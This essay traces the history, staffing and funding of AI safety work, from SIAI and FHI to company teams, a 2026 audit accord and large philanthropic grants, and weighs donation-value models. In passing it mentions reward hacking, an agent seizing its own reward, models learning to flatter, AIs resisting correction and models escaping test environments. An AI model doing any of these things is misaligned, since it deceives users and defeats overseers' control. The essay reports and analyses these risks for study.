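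This kind of indirect attention is most useful when the same remedy works against both the mild and the severe forms of a risk. A faster way to make vaccines would help in both mild and terrible pandemics, but a rule about which targets a drone may attack does very little to control an AI that resists correction. The commenter also noticed that AI's pioneers had done almost nothing about the risk even when they expected to succeed soon. That fits the theory, since no AI in the 1960s was causing the small harms that might have made them think about larger ones.

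### The people who wanted to build AGI

A few researchers who wanted to build or define AGI did write about the danger. Marcus Hutter contributed AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, but it allowed researchers to prove things about agents far more intelligent than their makers instead of just speculating about them. AIXI isn't a safety method, however, and an agent of this kind that could seize control of its own reward would have a strong incentive to do so.

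Shane Legg worked with Hutter on a formal measure of machine intelligence, which scores an agent by how well it does across many environments. The measure helps define "more capable" but doesn't show how to control a more capable system. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, where his interest in the risk mattered more than the measure did.

Bill Hibbard proposed a solution in 2001. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and designers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. This would avoid having to write down human values by hand. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence with such values might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. The example is silly, but the objection is a good one, because a measure of happiness that works on ordinary people may fail badly once a powerful system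 searches for whatever scores highest on it. A milder version of this problem occurs when language models trained on human approval learn to flatter.

In his argument about AI drives, Omohundro mainly diagnosed the problem. He later suggested using limited systems with proven safety properties to help build each more powerful one. This would work for superhuman machines only if people could state and prove the right property at each step. Goertzel planned to begin with artificial toddlers and deliberately offered no finished answer for a system beyond human level.

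The work of the late 2000s compares with the four tests roughly as follows:

| Work | About losing control of highly capable AI? | Paid? | Results others can check? | Answers to critics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe agents | Only in part | Yes | Yes | Some follow-up papers |
| Software verification | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine ethics | Rarely | Yes | Some | Yes |
| AGI builders | Yes | Seldom for safety work | Few | Yes, often in public |

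None of these groups clearly passes all four. SIAI's supporters were therefore nearly right that hardly anyone in AI research was working on unfriendly AI, but wrong if they thought nobody competent was working on anything relevant. Weld and Etzioni's paper reappeared in a 2009 book on safety in systems with many agents. A donor could reasonably have paid someone with Gordon's training to work on Yudkowsky's problem.

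### From an open letter to the first company teams

The two literatures finally met in 2015. A conference on the future of AI produced an open letter and a list of research priorities, which Russell and colleagues wrote up with help from those attending. They divided the technical problem into four parts:

- Verification asks whether the designers built the system right.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system.
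- Security asks whether an outsider could manipulate it.
- Control asks whether people can still fix it after it starts running.

Each applied to self-driving cars as well as to machines that might surpass people, so a researcher could start with cars and publish in an ordinary journal. Russell and colleagues cited Weld and Etzioni's warning and Wallach and Allen's book alongside the problem of an AI that repeatedly modifies itself. They argued that a modest amount of research would make sense even if the probability of such an AI were merely non-negligible, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

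More than 8,000 people signed the letter. This made the subject much more respectable, but signing took far less effort than doing research. At the end of 2016 Google DeepMind had between three and four full-time equivalents working on technical safety (two people each spending half their time on it count as one), according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). OpenAI and Google Brain, then Google's other main AI laboratory, probably had between 0.5 and 1.5. MIRI, with seven research fellows, was still the largest group.

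*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts worldwide spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and FHI, and at about $6.6 million in 2016, across more than 50 organisations. The number of people grew more slowly than the spending. Several key researchers had moved from non-profits to DeepMind and OpenAI, where the paper uses an assumed cost of $300,000 each. Such a move could raise a researcher's cost roughly tenfold without adding anyone to the field. The figures exclude people who worked on verification or control for other reasons, so Gordon wouldn't have been counted.

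The companies' researchers turned the work toward problems that people could study in existing learning systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities, listed several. One was how to stop a robot from causing side effects that nobody had told it to avoid. Weld and Etzioni's softbot caused such a side effect when it deleted the wrong files. Another was reward hacking. Both problems matter more as systems become more capable, and researchers could test a proposed remedy and publish the result. Some of this work therefore had a good chance of passing all four tests.

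### How many people work on it now

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters. Its estimates for technical work include 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, 5 at Meta, 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute, and about 130 across sixteen university groups.

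These figures are rough. The list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. A reader who works on technical safety at a university raised a larger problem, which is that the list counts people at organisations known for AI safety rather than everyone who works on it. A professor who studies how to make language models honest but calls herself a language researcher may not appear. The reader thought the list left out far more people than it wrongly included.

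Conference papers suggest the same. An AI model sorted nearly 56,000 papers by title and abstract. It classed 9 of the papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 as AI safety, or 0.3 per cent, and 999 at the first two of those conferences held in 2026, or 8.3 per cent. Five of the nine papers in 2019 had ties to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with about one in six in 2026, so most of the growth now comes from researchers the usual counts leave out.

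The first test makes a great difference here too. More than a quarter of the 2,328 safety papers from all years are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 34 are mainly about scheming and deception, and nine about control, meaning ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Interpretability could help with an unfriendly AI, and much safety research never goes to these conferences. Still, the figure of one paper in twelve covers all kinds of safety research, not just work on machines escaping human control.

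The most recent broad count of safety staff at the companies dates from March 2026, when a Bloomberg columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search public profiles and websites. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3 per cent. Anthropic had 119 of them. The first three companies called the estimates too low but wouldn't provide their own. They may well be right, because if Kolter's 200 at OpenAI all belong in the total, only 54 people remain for Google DeepMind and xAI together. Anthropic argues that its key teams all do safety work, which is plausible but very hard for outsiders to check.

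Companies can also close safety teams. OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in 2023 and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power, but dissolved it within a year. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there, testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Kolter said that other teams had taken over some of the research. A head count doesn't show whether the remaining staff have enough computing power, or whether anyone will listen if they advise against a release.

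### Auditors by the end of the year

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that six companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are also to announce by 31 December how they will check that their models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

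These dates implement an accord the companies signed in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: controls that monitor each model during training and use, an internal team that checks that the controls work, an outside auditor that checks them again, and an independent board committee that oversees everything. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

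This fits the Less Wrong commenter's theory rather well. Infosecurity Magazine connects the accord's wording to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of models that went beyond their test environments. Those incidents did little damage, but they got governments and boards to pay attention to the problem, which a thought experiment about paperclips hadn't done. The remedy also applies to more serious cases better than rules for drones would, because a company that can't notice a model breaking into a website is unlikely to notice one trying to escape.

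But the new teams will mostly inspect existing safeguards, and the accord doesn't require research on how to control a system more capable than its makers. A company that already has a safety team may need to do little more than reassign some of its members. The timetable is also odd, because the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired someone to audit those controls.

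The auditors will depend on methods that their own profession considers inadequate. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is difficult to make test results meaningful outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as researchers move from single models to systems of several interacting agents. NPR also found that outside evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. Under the accord, the auditors will report to a committee of the board of the company they audit.

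## Who worked on the risk outside AI research

Around 2010, most AI researchers worked on other problems, but a few people outside the field were paid to think about machines more intelligent than humans. Nearly all of them worked for SIAI in California or FHI in Oxford, both of which also worked on subjects other than AI.

### The Singularity Institute's budget

When GiveWell interviewed SIAI in February 2011, the institute had four full-time employees. According to Karnofsky's notes, Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. A Fellows programme, which housed interested people for a few months while they worked on SIAI's problems, cost about $15,000 a month. The salaries and the programme come to about $406,000 a year, out of total costs that SIAI put at about $500,000.

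SIAI's gross receipts were $631,794 in 2009. In the year before the interview it took in between $500,000 and $700,000. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $250,000 of that, or between a third and a half. SIAI didn't ask GiveWell for more money and had no immediate plans that needed it, although it thought a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

*SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the institute's tax filings, found a surplus in every year since 2002 except 2008. Three people gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, though the reviewer had expected many small donors. SIAI's savings would not have covered a year's costs. In 2009 it reported a theft of $118,803, almost a fifth of that year's receipts. The reviewer still considered the finances sound and decided to donate.

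### Decision theory, secrecy and a conference

SIAI's central technical question was how an AI could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. As part of this work, SIAI looked for a better decision theory, meaning a rule for choosing between actions.

Suppose a program plays a game against an exact copy of itself, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A standard decision rule treats the copy's choice as fixed. Defecting then looks better whatever the copy does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than nothing. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 point each. But identical programs in identical situations always choose alike, so a program that took this into account would cooperate and get 3.

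Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which he set out in 2010, has a program choose as if it were deciding the output of all its copies at once. This relates to goal stability because an AI able to inspect itself might replace a decision rule that kept losing points, and its designers would struggle to predict the replacement. In his exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn mentioned that SIAI's tools in development included a decision theory that stays consistent under this kind of self-inspection. The theory applies most directly to an AI that follows an explicit decision rule, which today's language models don't.

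SIAI published very little of its technical work. From 2005 to 2007 Yudkowsky and three colleagues studied the mathematics of self-modifying AI, but kept almost all of their work private, partly because they didn't want to speed up AGI research before safety research had caught up. SIAI gave GiveWell a similar reason in 2011 for its doubts about patents and commercial products. *SIAI* lists five papers and five talks for 2009, on subjects such as machine ethics, arms control and forecasting. In March 2012 Muehlhauser reported that SIAI had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than it had produced from 2001 to 2011.

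Secrecy makes sense if a result would help someone build a dangerous AI. But an outsider can't tell a secret discovery from no discovery, so unpublished work gave donors no reason to think SIAI was making progress.

Much of SIAI's visible work aimed to find and train people. It had held the Singularity Summit, a public conference on future technology, every year since 2006. The Summit was free until 2008 and was making money by 2010. In 2011 Yudkowsky was turning his essays on reasoning into books. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to interpret confusing research on subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that people can be skilled at making sense of the world. Donations to SIAI for preventing unfriendly AI therefore also paid for some work only indirectly connected to that goal.

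Tallinn thought SIAI's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. SIAI was the first group to bring it to his attention, and he found that AI developers didn't necessarily know about it.

One of SIAI's largest practical effects in these years may have been to help start a company that brought AGI closer, an effect its donors may not have wanted. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. DeepMind later hired safety researchers, but it set out to build AGI.

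### Three researchers in Oxford

FHI was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty and had the academic standing that SIAI lacked. In its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, according to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg worked there and warns that his history isn't unbiased.

FHI's initial funding came from James Martin, through the Oxford school named after him, and totalled £1.3 million from 2006 to 2012, or less than £200,000 a year. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving memory or concentration. FHI published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg says researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to bring in money.

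FHI's members had discussed AI for years without making it a core part of their academic research. That began to change in 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI grew too long and eventually became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Carl Shulman, a research associate at FHI, told GiveWell that by September 2013 it had a budget of $1.1 million and the equivalent of 12 full-time employees across all its subjects (*A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013*, 2013).

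In 2010, the two institutes together probably spent well below $1 million on unfriendly AI. SIAI's $500,000 covered the conference and the training of rationalists as well as research, and FHI had not yet hired anyone specifically for technical AI safety.

### Smaller groups, and how many there were

Three other non-profits sometimes appear on lists of organisations concerned with the risk. One is the Lifeboat Foundation, an American group that relies heavily on volunteers and a very large advisory board. It has programmes on many possible disasters, including asteroids, nanotechnology and unfriendly AI, but it had no research team comparable to SIAI's.

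The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson started in 1986, focused mainly on nanotechnology and mattered to work on AI risk chiefly as a meeting place. At a Foresight gathering in May 2000, Yudkowsky and the Atkinses discussed founding SIAI, and Peterson later became an adviser to it.

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded in 2004, published commentary on human enhancement, other new technologies and existential risk. It helped circulate Bostrom's ideas but didn't do technical research on controlling AI.

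People who knew these groups well gave different totals because they were counting different things:

| Who counted | What he counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, May 2011 | Safety-conscious research groups like SIAI | 2 to 5 |
| Muehlhauser, March 2012 | Major research institutes largely focused on existential risk | 2 (SIAI and FHI) |
| Shulman, September 2013 | Organisations that explicitly work on existential risk | 5 |

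Shulman's five organisations were FHI, MIRI, IEET, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and a new centre at Cambridge that had one employee. None of the three men was neutral. Tallinn donated to SIAI, Shulman worked with FHI, and Muehlhauser ran SIAI, which had an interest in telling donors that almost nobody else was working on the risk. But the spending figures support what they said, since MIRI and FHI still accounted for nearly all the spending that *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* counted for 2014.

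The groups also overlapped. Bostrom ran FHI, co-founded IEET and had advised SIAI. The blog that led to Less Wrong began with FHI's involvement, and the Cambridge centre shared its only employee with FHI. Because the five organisations drew on the same small circle of people, they were likely to have the same blind spots, and there were fewer independent attempts to understand the problem than there were organisations.

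### Musk's $10 million and the first large funder

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge dates from 2012. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed in 2014, then the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. These institutes gave academics somewhere to study the risk without joining MIRI (formerly SIAI).

In 2015 Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants. Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, reported that more than 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million. A lack of money had evidently been one reason so few researchers worked on AI safety, although some applicants were probably just relabeling research they already wanted to do.

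Spending on AI safety reached $3.3 million in 2015, and by 2016 MIRI's budget alone was as large as the whole field's in 2014. In 2015, Musk, Thiel and others also announced $1 billion for OpenAI, about 300 times what the field spent on safety that year. They didn't pay the whole sum at once, so the true ratio for that year was smaller. OpenAI was then a non-profit and promised that AGI would benefit everyone, but its main business was building AI.

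Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, made AI a priority in 2016. In 2015, it had worried that early research would become redundant because people would do the most important work later, when the risks were closer and easier to understand. But it thought early work might still be worthwhile because building a mature research field could take many years. By 2023, it had given $330 million to work on AI risk, according to Campos and Schiff.

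In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. The OpenAI grant is still disputed. Critics say it increased the risk by helping OpenAI speed up AI progress. Defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy a say in the company's approach to safety. If the money was easy to replace, the grant's benefit must have come from that influence. OpenAI's later decision to dissolve its superalignment team suggests that the influence didn't last.

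Relying on a few rich people also made the field's income unpredictable. Thiel seems to have stopped giving in this area after 2015. MIRI received several donations in 2017 from people who had made money in cryptocurrency. A rise in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum helped Tallinn increase his grants to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX started a fund that entered the field in 2022, but the exchange and the fund both collapsed that November, leaving projects that depended on the fund in doubt.

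### How FHI closed and MIRI changed course

FHI grew quickly after *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and FHI reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic. Its largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Sandberg says that the philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, so a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. Getting one small grant into FHI's account took 308 emails after the funder and the university had both approved it. Many researchers left during the freeze. The faculty announced in late 2023 that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames a mismatch between a fast-moving institute and a slow bureaucracy. The faculty might explain the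 closure differently, but nothing Sandberg says suggests that FHI closed because people had lost interest in its subject.

MIRI survived but largely changed what it does. In 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping its research private by default, which made its progress even harder to judge. By the end of 2020 it had concluded that its main research programme wasn't working well enough. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected researchers to solve the problem in time without a halt to AI development. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

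Outsiders can examine MIRI's argument for a halt, though they could rarely examine its research. But running a public campaign takes different skills from doing mathematics, and MIRI's long study of self-modifying agents doesn't give it special knowledge of how to negotiate or enforce an international ban.

### Governments begin to pay

In 2010 no government had an institute for this work. In 2023 Britain set up what is now called the AI Security Institute, and the United States followed. The British institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year (about $89 million). Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models and puts its American equivalent's budget at $10 million.

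In October 2026, after several security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the British government promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money was part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security.

Most of the package is for other dangers. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists £165 million for protection against biological threats, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £60 million for the first phase of a national cyber defence scheme. These measures would help against criminals and hostile states even if no AI ever escaped human control. The item closest to unfriendly AI is a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue and, according to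 Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), gets £40 million.

The institute's work is similarly mixed. It tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer, and whether people could lose control of the models. That may be why an outside count found only 50 people there working on technical AI safety in 2025. Even so, Britain now spends about 175 times as much on the institute each year as SIAI spent on everything in 2011.

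### A billion dollars a year

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest private funder of AI safety. In March 2026, its *2025 Letter from the CEO* warned that the organization's AI grants might not rise dramatically that year, but they did. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026.

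| Year | What the figure covers | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | SIAI's yearly costs | about 0.5 million |
| 2014 | All groups explicitly working on AI safety | 1.75 million |
| 2015 | The same | 3.3 million |
| 2016 | The same | 6.6 million |
| 2024 | Coefficient Giving's commitments | 168 million |
| 2025 | The same | 351 million |
| 2026 | The same (expected) | over 1 billion |

The early rows show groups' spending in a year, whereas the recent ones show a single funder's promises, sometimes for several years ahead. Coefficient Giving's figures also include security work and programmes that bring new people into the field. Its grants for technical safety research came to $157 million in 2025, less than half of that year's total. Other donors have grown too. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy people on their giving, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025.

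Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who has also been chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. The grant is 320 times what SIAI spent in 2011. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after first speaking with him. Such speed is valuable if advanced AI is only a few years away, but it leaves less time to check whether a plan is good. Most grants now need approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated them.

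The number of people has grown much less than the funding. In 2010, SIAI's staff and fellows, plus the share of FHI's time spent on AI, probably amounted to fewer than 20 people. In September 2025, the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, including policy and advocacy. Researchers now cost far more because companies compete for them and their experiments need expensive computers.

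AI development has also grown enormously. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta made well over $300 billion in capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. That was more than $850 for every dollar that Coefficient Giving committed that year. The comparison is rough, since data centres also run ordinary websites and the companies pay for some safety research themselves, but only a very large correction would make the two sums similar.

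Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time, not money, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. SIAI, with a budget roughly 2,000 times smaller, also told GiveWell in 2011 that it had no immediate plans for more money.

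## How the size of the risk is turned into a case for more work

An extra donation does little good if the recipients can't use it well. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) describes many people who overlooked this. They thought charities working against human extinction must be the best to support, because saving the human race is so valuable that any imaginable chance of success would justify the cost.

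That reasoning considers only how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is, which together make up its importance. A donor also needs to know how neglected the problem is and whether more work would reduce the risk. For example, one danger might have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, but so many people already work on it that another $1 million would remove only a millionth of that risk. A second danger might have a 1 per cent chance, but so few people work on it that $1 million would remove a ten-thousandth of the risk. Spending the money on the second danger would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, compared with one in ten million for the first.

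The priority claim therefore doesn't follow even from the default claim. If unfriendly AI were almost certain to kill everyone and nobody could do anything about it, donors would do more good by buying malaria nets.

### Sinick's request for a comparison

Sinick asked SIAI for this kind of reasoning in August 2010, in the Less Wrong post that compared Yudkowsky with Grothendieck. He understood SIAI to believe that promoting Friendly AI research was the best way for an organisation like itself to prevent an existential catastrophe. He wrote that SIAI needed to support this belief with a quantitative comparison between work on AI and work on other existential risks, and that he knew of none. He then answered five arguments people had given for putting AI first.

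One argument was that runaway superhuman AI would arrive soon. Yudkowsky had guessed that it would take one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. Sinick agreed that this would settle the matter if it were true, but he had seen no detailed reason to believe it. A commenter replied that nobody could provide the analysis he wanted, because anyone who knew exactly what stood in the way of AGI would be close to building it. Yudkowsky's dates look much more plausible now than they did then. But Sinick conceded too much, because an early date is a reason to work on AI only if the work can help in time.

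Two other arguments depended on timing. Some people said that a Friendly AI would protect humanity from every other danger. Sinick agreed, but pointed out that people might have to survive those dangers for a long time without its help. Vladimir Nesov, a Less Wrong member, argued that humanity must eventually get Friendly AI right to survive, so people might as well start now. Sinick respected this argument but didn't think it justified starting now, because the same people could be preventing a nearer catastrophe.

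He was less convincing about neglectedness. When people said dangers from advanced technology received unusually little attention, he answered that the same was true of all existential risks. A commenter objected that nuclear war, global warming and drug-resistant pandemics had received far more serious study than AI or nanotechnology. Another suggested that AI might be the best use of extra money even if it wasn't the largest risk, because so few people were working on it. SIAI and FHI had tiny budgets, which supports both commenters.

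The last argument was that most other disasters would leave survivors. Sinick replied that a disaster is still existential if it permanently prevents the survivors from building a much better world. A commenter answered with Bostrom's calculation in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years in settling the universe. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million. If a nuclear war would set humanity back 10,000 years, making it 10 percentage points less likely avoids an expected delay of 1,000 years. Lowering existential risk by just 0.0001 percentage points would be worth as much.

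This assumes that the survivors recover. Another commenter doubted that they could, because earlier generations have used up much of the easily reached oil, coal and ore. If they never recovered, the war would be an existential catastrophe after all, and nobody in the discussion knew how likely recovery was.

Sinick concluded that people should gather more information about all existential risks before concentrating on one. He didn't compare the risks himself. Estimates of their probabilities are too rough to support a ranking, so a useful comparison would have to rely mostly on how neglected each risk is and what extra work on it could achieve. In 2014 he added a note that SIAI, by then renamed MIRI, had changed substantially and that his criticisms no longer applied.

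### Twenty-one lives per dollar

In 2011, some participants at the Rationality Minicamp, a short course in reasoning, tried to calculate what extra work on AI could achieve. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* presents their model. It assumes that one researcher, chosen at random from the whole field, will have the key insight needed to build an AI, and that humanity will survive if and only if that researcher takes safety seriously. Donors can then reduce the risk by paying for papers that persuade more researchers. The model has three quantities:

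- *A* is the probability that people create an AI.
- *R* is the share of researchers whom 100 good papers on safety would persuade.
- *C* is the cost of one good paper.

If each paper does a hundredth of the persuading, one dollar reduces the risk by

*A* · *R* / (100 · *C*)

The post sets *A* at 0.1, *R* at 0.3 and *C* at $100,000, the cost of employing a graduate student for a year. The answer is three in a billion. For a world of seven billion people, that is 21 expected lives per dollar, or less than five cents a life. The post gives "a little over two", which is too low by a factor of ten.

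The post also makes a mistake in the value of *A*. It defines *A* as the chance that people create an AI but, as one reader noticed, fills in a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the chance of creating AI is 90 per cent and the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, the model implies that only about 11 per cent of researchers are careless, so no number of papers could persuade another 30 per cent.

The author was suspicious of such an enormous result, but thought the work would still be an extraordinarily good deal unless its estimated value were cut by a further factor of at least 1,000, and couldn't find a reason to cut it that much. Dividing the value by 1,000 would put the cost at about $48 per life saved. GiveWell had estimated in 2009 that VillageReach, a health charity, would save lives for less than $1,000 each, so even after that cut the papers might be about twenty times more cost-effective.

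The argument depends nearly entirely on the assumption that a researcher who takes safety seriously will build a safe AI. Yudkowsky objected that worrying about safety doesn't give a researcher the ability to achieve it. She would still have to solve the problem of Friendly AI, perhaps with completely different methods from the ones that were about to succeed. If she couldn't, the best she could do would be to stop, and the next researcher in line would build the dangerous AI instead. He wrote that if persuasion were enough, he would put practically all his efforts into publicity and academia.

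A reader called GuySrinivasan tried to quantify these problems, and first divided the benefit by 10 because other researchers would probably have the same insight soon afterwards, so caution would mostly cause a short delay. GuySrinivasan suggested a further division by about 30 because many persuaded researchers would agree that safety was important but not manage to act on it well. Another reader asked why *A* should be 10 per cent and not 0.000001 per cent, in which case building wells in Africa would save more lives.

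| Version of the model | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|
| As published, with the arithmetic corrected | $0.05 |
| With GuySrinivasan's two penalties | $14 |
| With the penalty of 1,000 | $48 |
| With *A* at 0.000001 per cent | about $480,000 |

Someone who had been at the Minicamp pointed out that commercial or military competition rewards speed, so the first team to succeed is likely to be more reckless than a randomly chosen one. The commenter also asked why a group capable of building an AI wouldn't take precautions anyway once it saw real progress, if safety was so easy. If it did, the papers would make little difference.

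The formula also gives every paper the same value. One reader doubted that an eleventh paper warning that AGI is dangerous would add anything to the first ten. Another replied that researchers could write about more specific problems, such as whether a particular kind of goal system is stable, and spread concern about safety that way. The formula cannot give a negative answer either, although the real effect might be harmful. A reader worried that calling AI a weapon would attract the military, and that slowing down the careful teams would help the careless ones win.

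Yudkowsky's objection makes persuasion look much less valuable, but not worthless. A commenter argued that the main benefit of convincing academics would be that some would start working on Friendly AI themselves, since universities employed far more clever people than SIAI ever would. That is a better argument for the papers than the one in the model, and after 2015 many academics did join the field.

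SIAI didn't endorse the Minicamp model, but its own Anna Salamon had attempted a similar estimate. Her talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, which The New Atlantis covered, was subtitled "A back-of-the-envelope calculation". A critic later quoted her result of eight lives saved per dollar but left out her warning not to trust the calculation too much.

### People who don't exist yet

These calculations count only people alive today. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom argued that the main loss from extinction would be the lives that could have come later. If the Earth remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 people could live lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. His estimates are much larger if people settle other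 galaxies or if minds can run on computers.

With 10^16 future lives at stake, the Minicamp model gives 30 million expected lives per dollar. The penalty of 1,000 reduces this to 30,000, which still appears far better than any ordinary charity can do. But the argument applies equally to pandemics and nuclear wars that could end humanity. It might persuade a donor to move money from malaria to existential risks, but she would still need the comparison that Sinick asked for to choose among those risks.

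Bostrom's argument also assumes that a good life has the same value whenever it happens, and that preventing a future person from existing is a loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, he considered the alternative view that we have obligations mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway. On that view, sudden extinction would be bad chiefly because each living person would lose an average of about 40 years of life. That is a very large disaster, but he put it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so a donor who holds this view should consider where she can help most. He added that this conclusion might change if some people alive today could live long enough to enjoy an extremely advanced civilisation.

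Another case for large spending gives no weight to future generations. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American government agencies put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's yearly output per person. Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of their national income in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

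In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction in about a decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year until the danger has passed. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of national income, or nearly $7,000 a year for each American. The $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 is about $3 for each American.

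But the best amount was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, a society should spend nothing, even with the risk still at 1 per cent. Nobody has measured how effective such spending is. The estimate also covers people using AI to make something like a deadly virus, so only part of the money would go towards unfriendly AI.

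### Pascal's Mugging

If the future is large enough, even a tiny chance of saving it seems worth pursuing. Yudkowsky gave an extreme example of this reasoning in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless you hand over five dollars. He is almost certainly lying, but he can choose a number so huge that even a minute probability he is telling the truth gives an enormous expected loss. Anyone who strictly follows such calculations has to pay. Yudkowsky wouldn't have paid, but he admitted he had no satisfactory rule to explain why.

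GiveWell responds by combining any rough estimate with what the donor already believed about how much good an action usually does. Similarly, people choosing a restaurant are less impressed by three reviews that average five stars than by 200 that average 4.75, because three reviews could easily be misleading.

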